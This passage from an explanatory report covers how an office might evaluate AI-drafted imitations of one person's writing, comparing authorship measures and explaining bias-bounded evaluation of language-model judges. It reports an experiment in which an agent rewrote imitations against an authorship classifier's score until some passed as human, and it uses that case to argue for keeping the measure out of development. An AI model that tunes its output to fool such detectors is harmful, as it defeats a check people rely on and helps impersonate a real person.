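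Such disagreements seem to be common. In *PersonalBench*, the authorship embedding, a language-model judge and simple counts of stylistic features had correlations below 0.07 with one another. Noise may partly explain this, or the imitations may have been too similar in quality for any measure to rank them consistently. Whatever the cause, agreement with one of these measures is weak evidence of agreement with another.

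The right test depends on what the office wants the drafts to do. If Ruth has to be willing to send them, the test should be her own choices between unlabelled drafts, even if an embedding still detects the model. If her colleagues are supposed to believe she wrote them, the office should test her colleagues, who may notice things she doesn't. Gupta and Ishihara point out that a text can fail an authorship test and still convince human readers. An embedding is most relevant if the drafts have to pass as hers under forensic analysis. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found that established forensic methods still separated prompted imitations from the real author's writing.

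The office should choose its measure before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to pick one on which its preferred program does well. It should also keep that measure out of the software's development. Maier and colleagues had an Opus 4.7 agent rewrite five imitations up to 20 times each, using the classifier's score as feedback. Two of the five then passed as human, and the other three came much closer.

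### What bias-bounded evaluation guarantees

Foil tests measure whether a judge is right. Feuer and colleagues offer a guarantee about something else, which is how much irrelevant changes can move its scores. Their method, bias-bounded evaluation, has the judge score a set of texts and then score versions with changes that shouldn't matter, such as different formatting. The typical size of the resulting change is the judge's sensitivity, *S*. The method then pulls all the scores towards a central value and adds a little random noise. The guarantee is that

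probability(scores change by more than *τ*) ≤ *δ*

where the office chooses the tolerance *τ* and the failure rate *δ*. The change is the square root of the summed squared changes in all the scores.

The guarantee requires *τ* to be greater than *S*√(2/*δ*). For a failure rate of 1%, the tolerance must be more than 14 times the sensitivity. Suppose formatting typically moves a judge's scores by 0.1 and the office wants a tolerance of 0.5. The scores must then shrink to about a third of their original spread. Two drafts that were 2 points apart end up about 0.7 apart, so a tolerance of 0.5 covers most of the gap between them.

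The adjustment relies mostly on shrinking the scores. The theorem sets a maximum for the noise but no minimum, and less noise keeps the scores closer to the original ones. With a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%, the adjusted scores of four judges had correlations of 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

The method needs no human labels, but its guarantee covers only the texts that the judge scored and the kinds of change that the researchers tried. The guarantee extends to an unknown bias only if that bias moves the scores no more than the measured biases do. It also assumes that enough changes were tried to estimate the sensitivity well.

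Feuer and colleagues do not claim that the scores are accurate. A judge that gave every draft a 5 would easily meet the guarantee, because its sensitivity would be zero. For Ruth's office, the method could limit how much a bullet point or an extra line break affects a draft's score, but only tests with known answers can show whether the judge recognises her writing.
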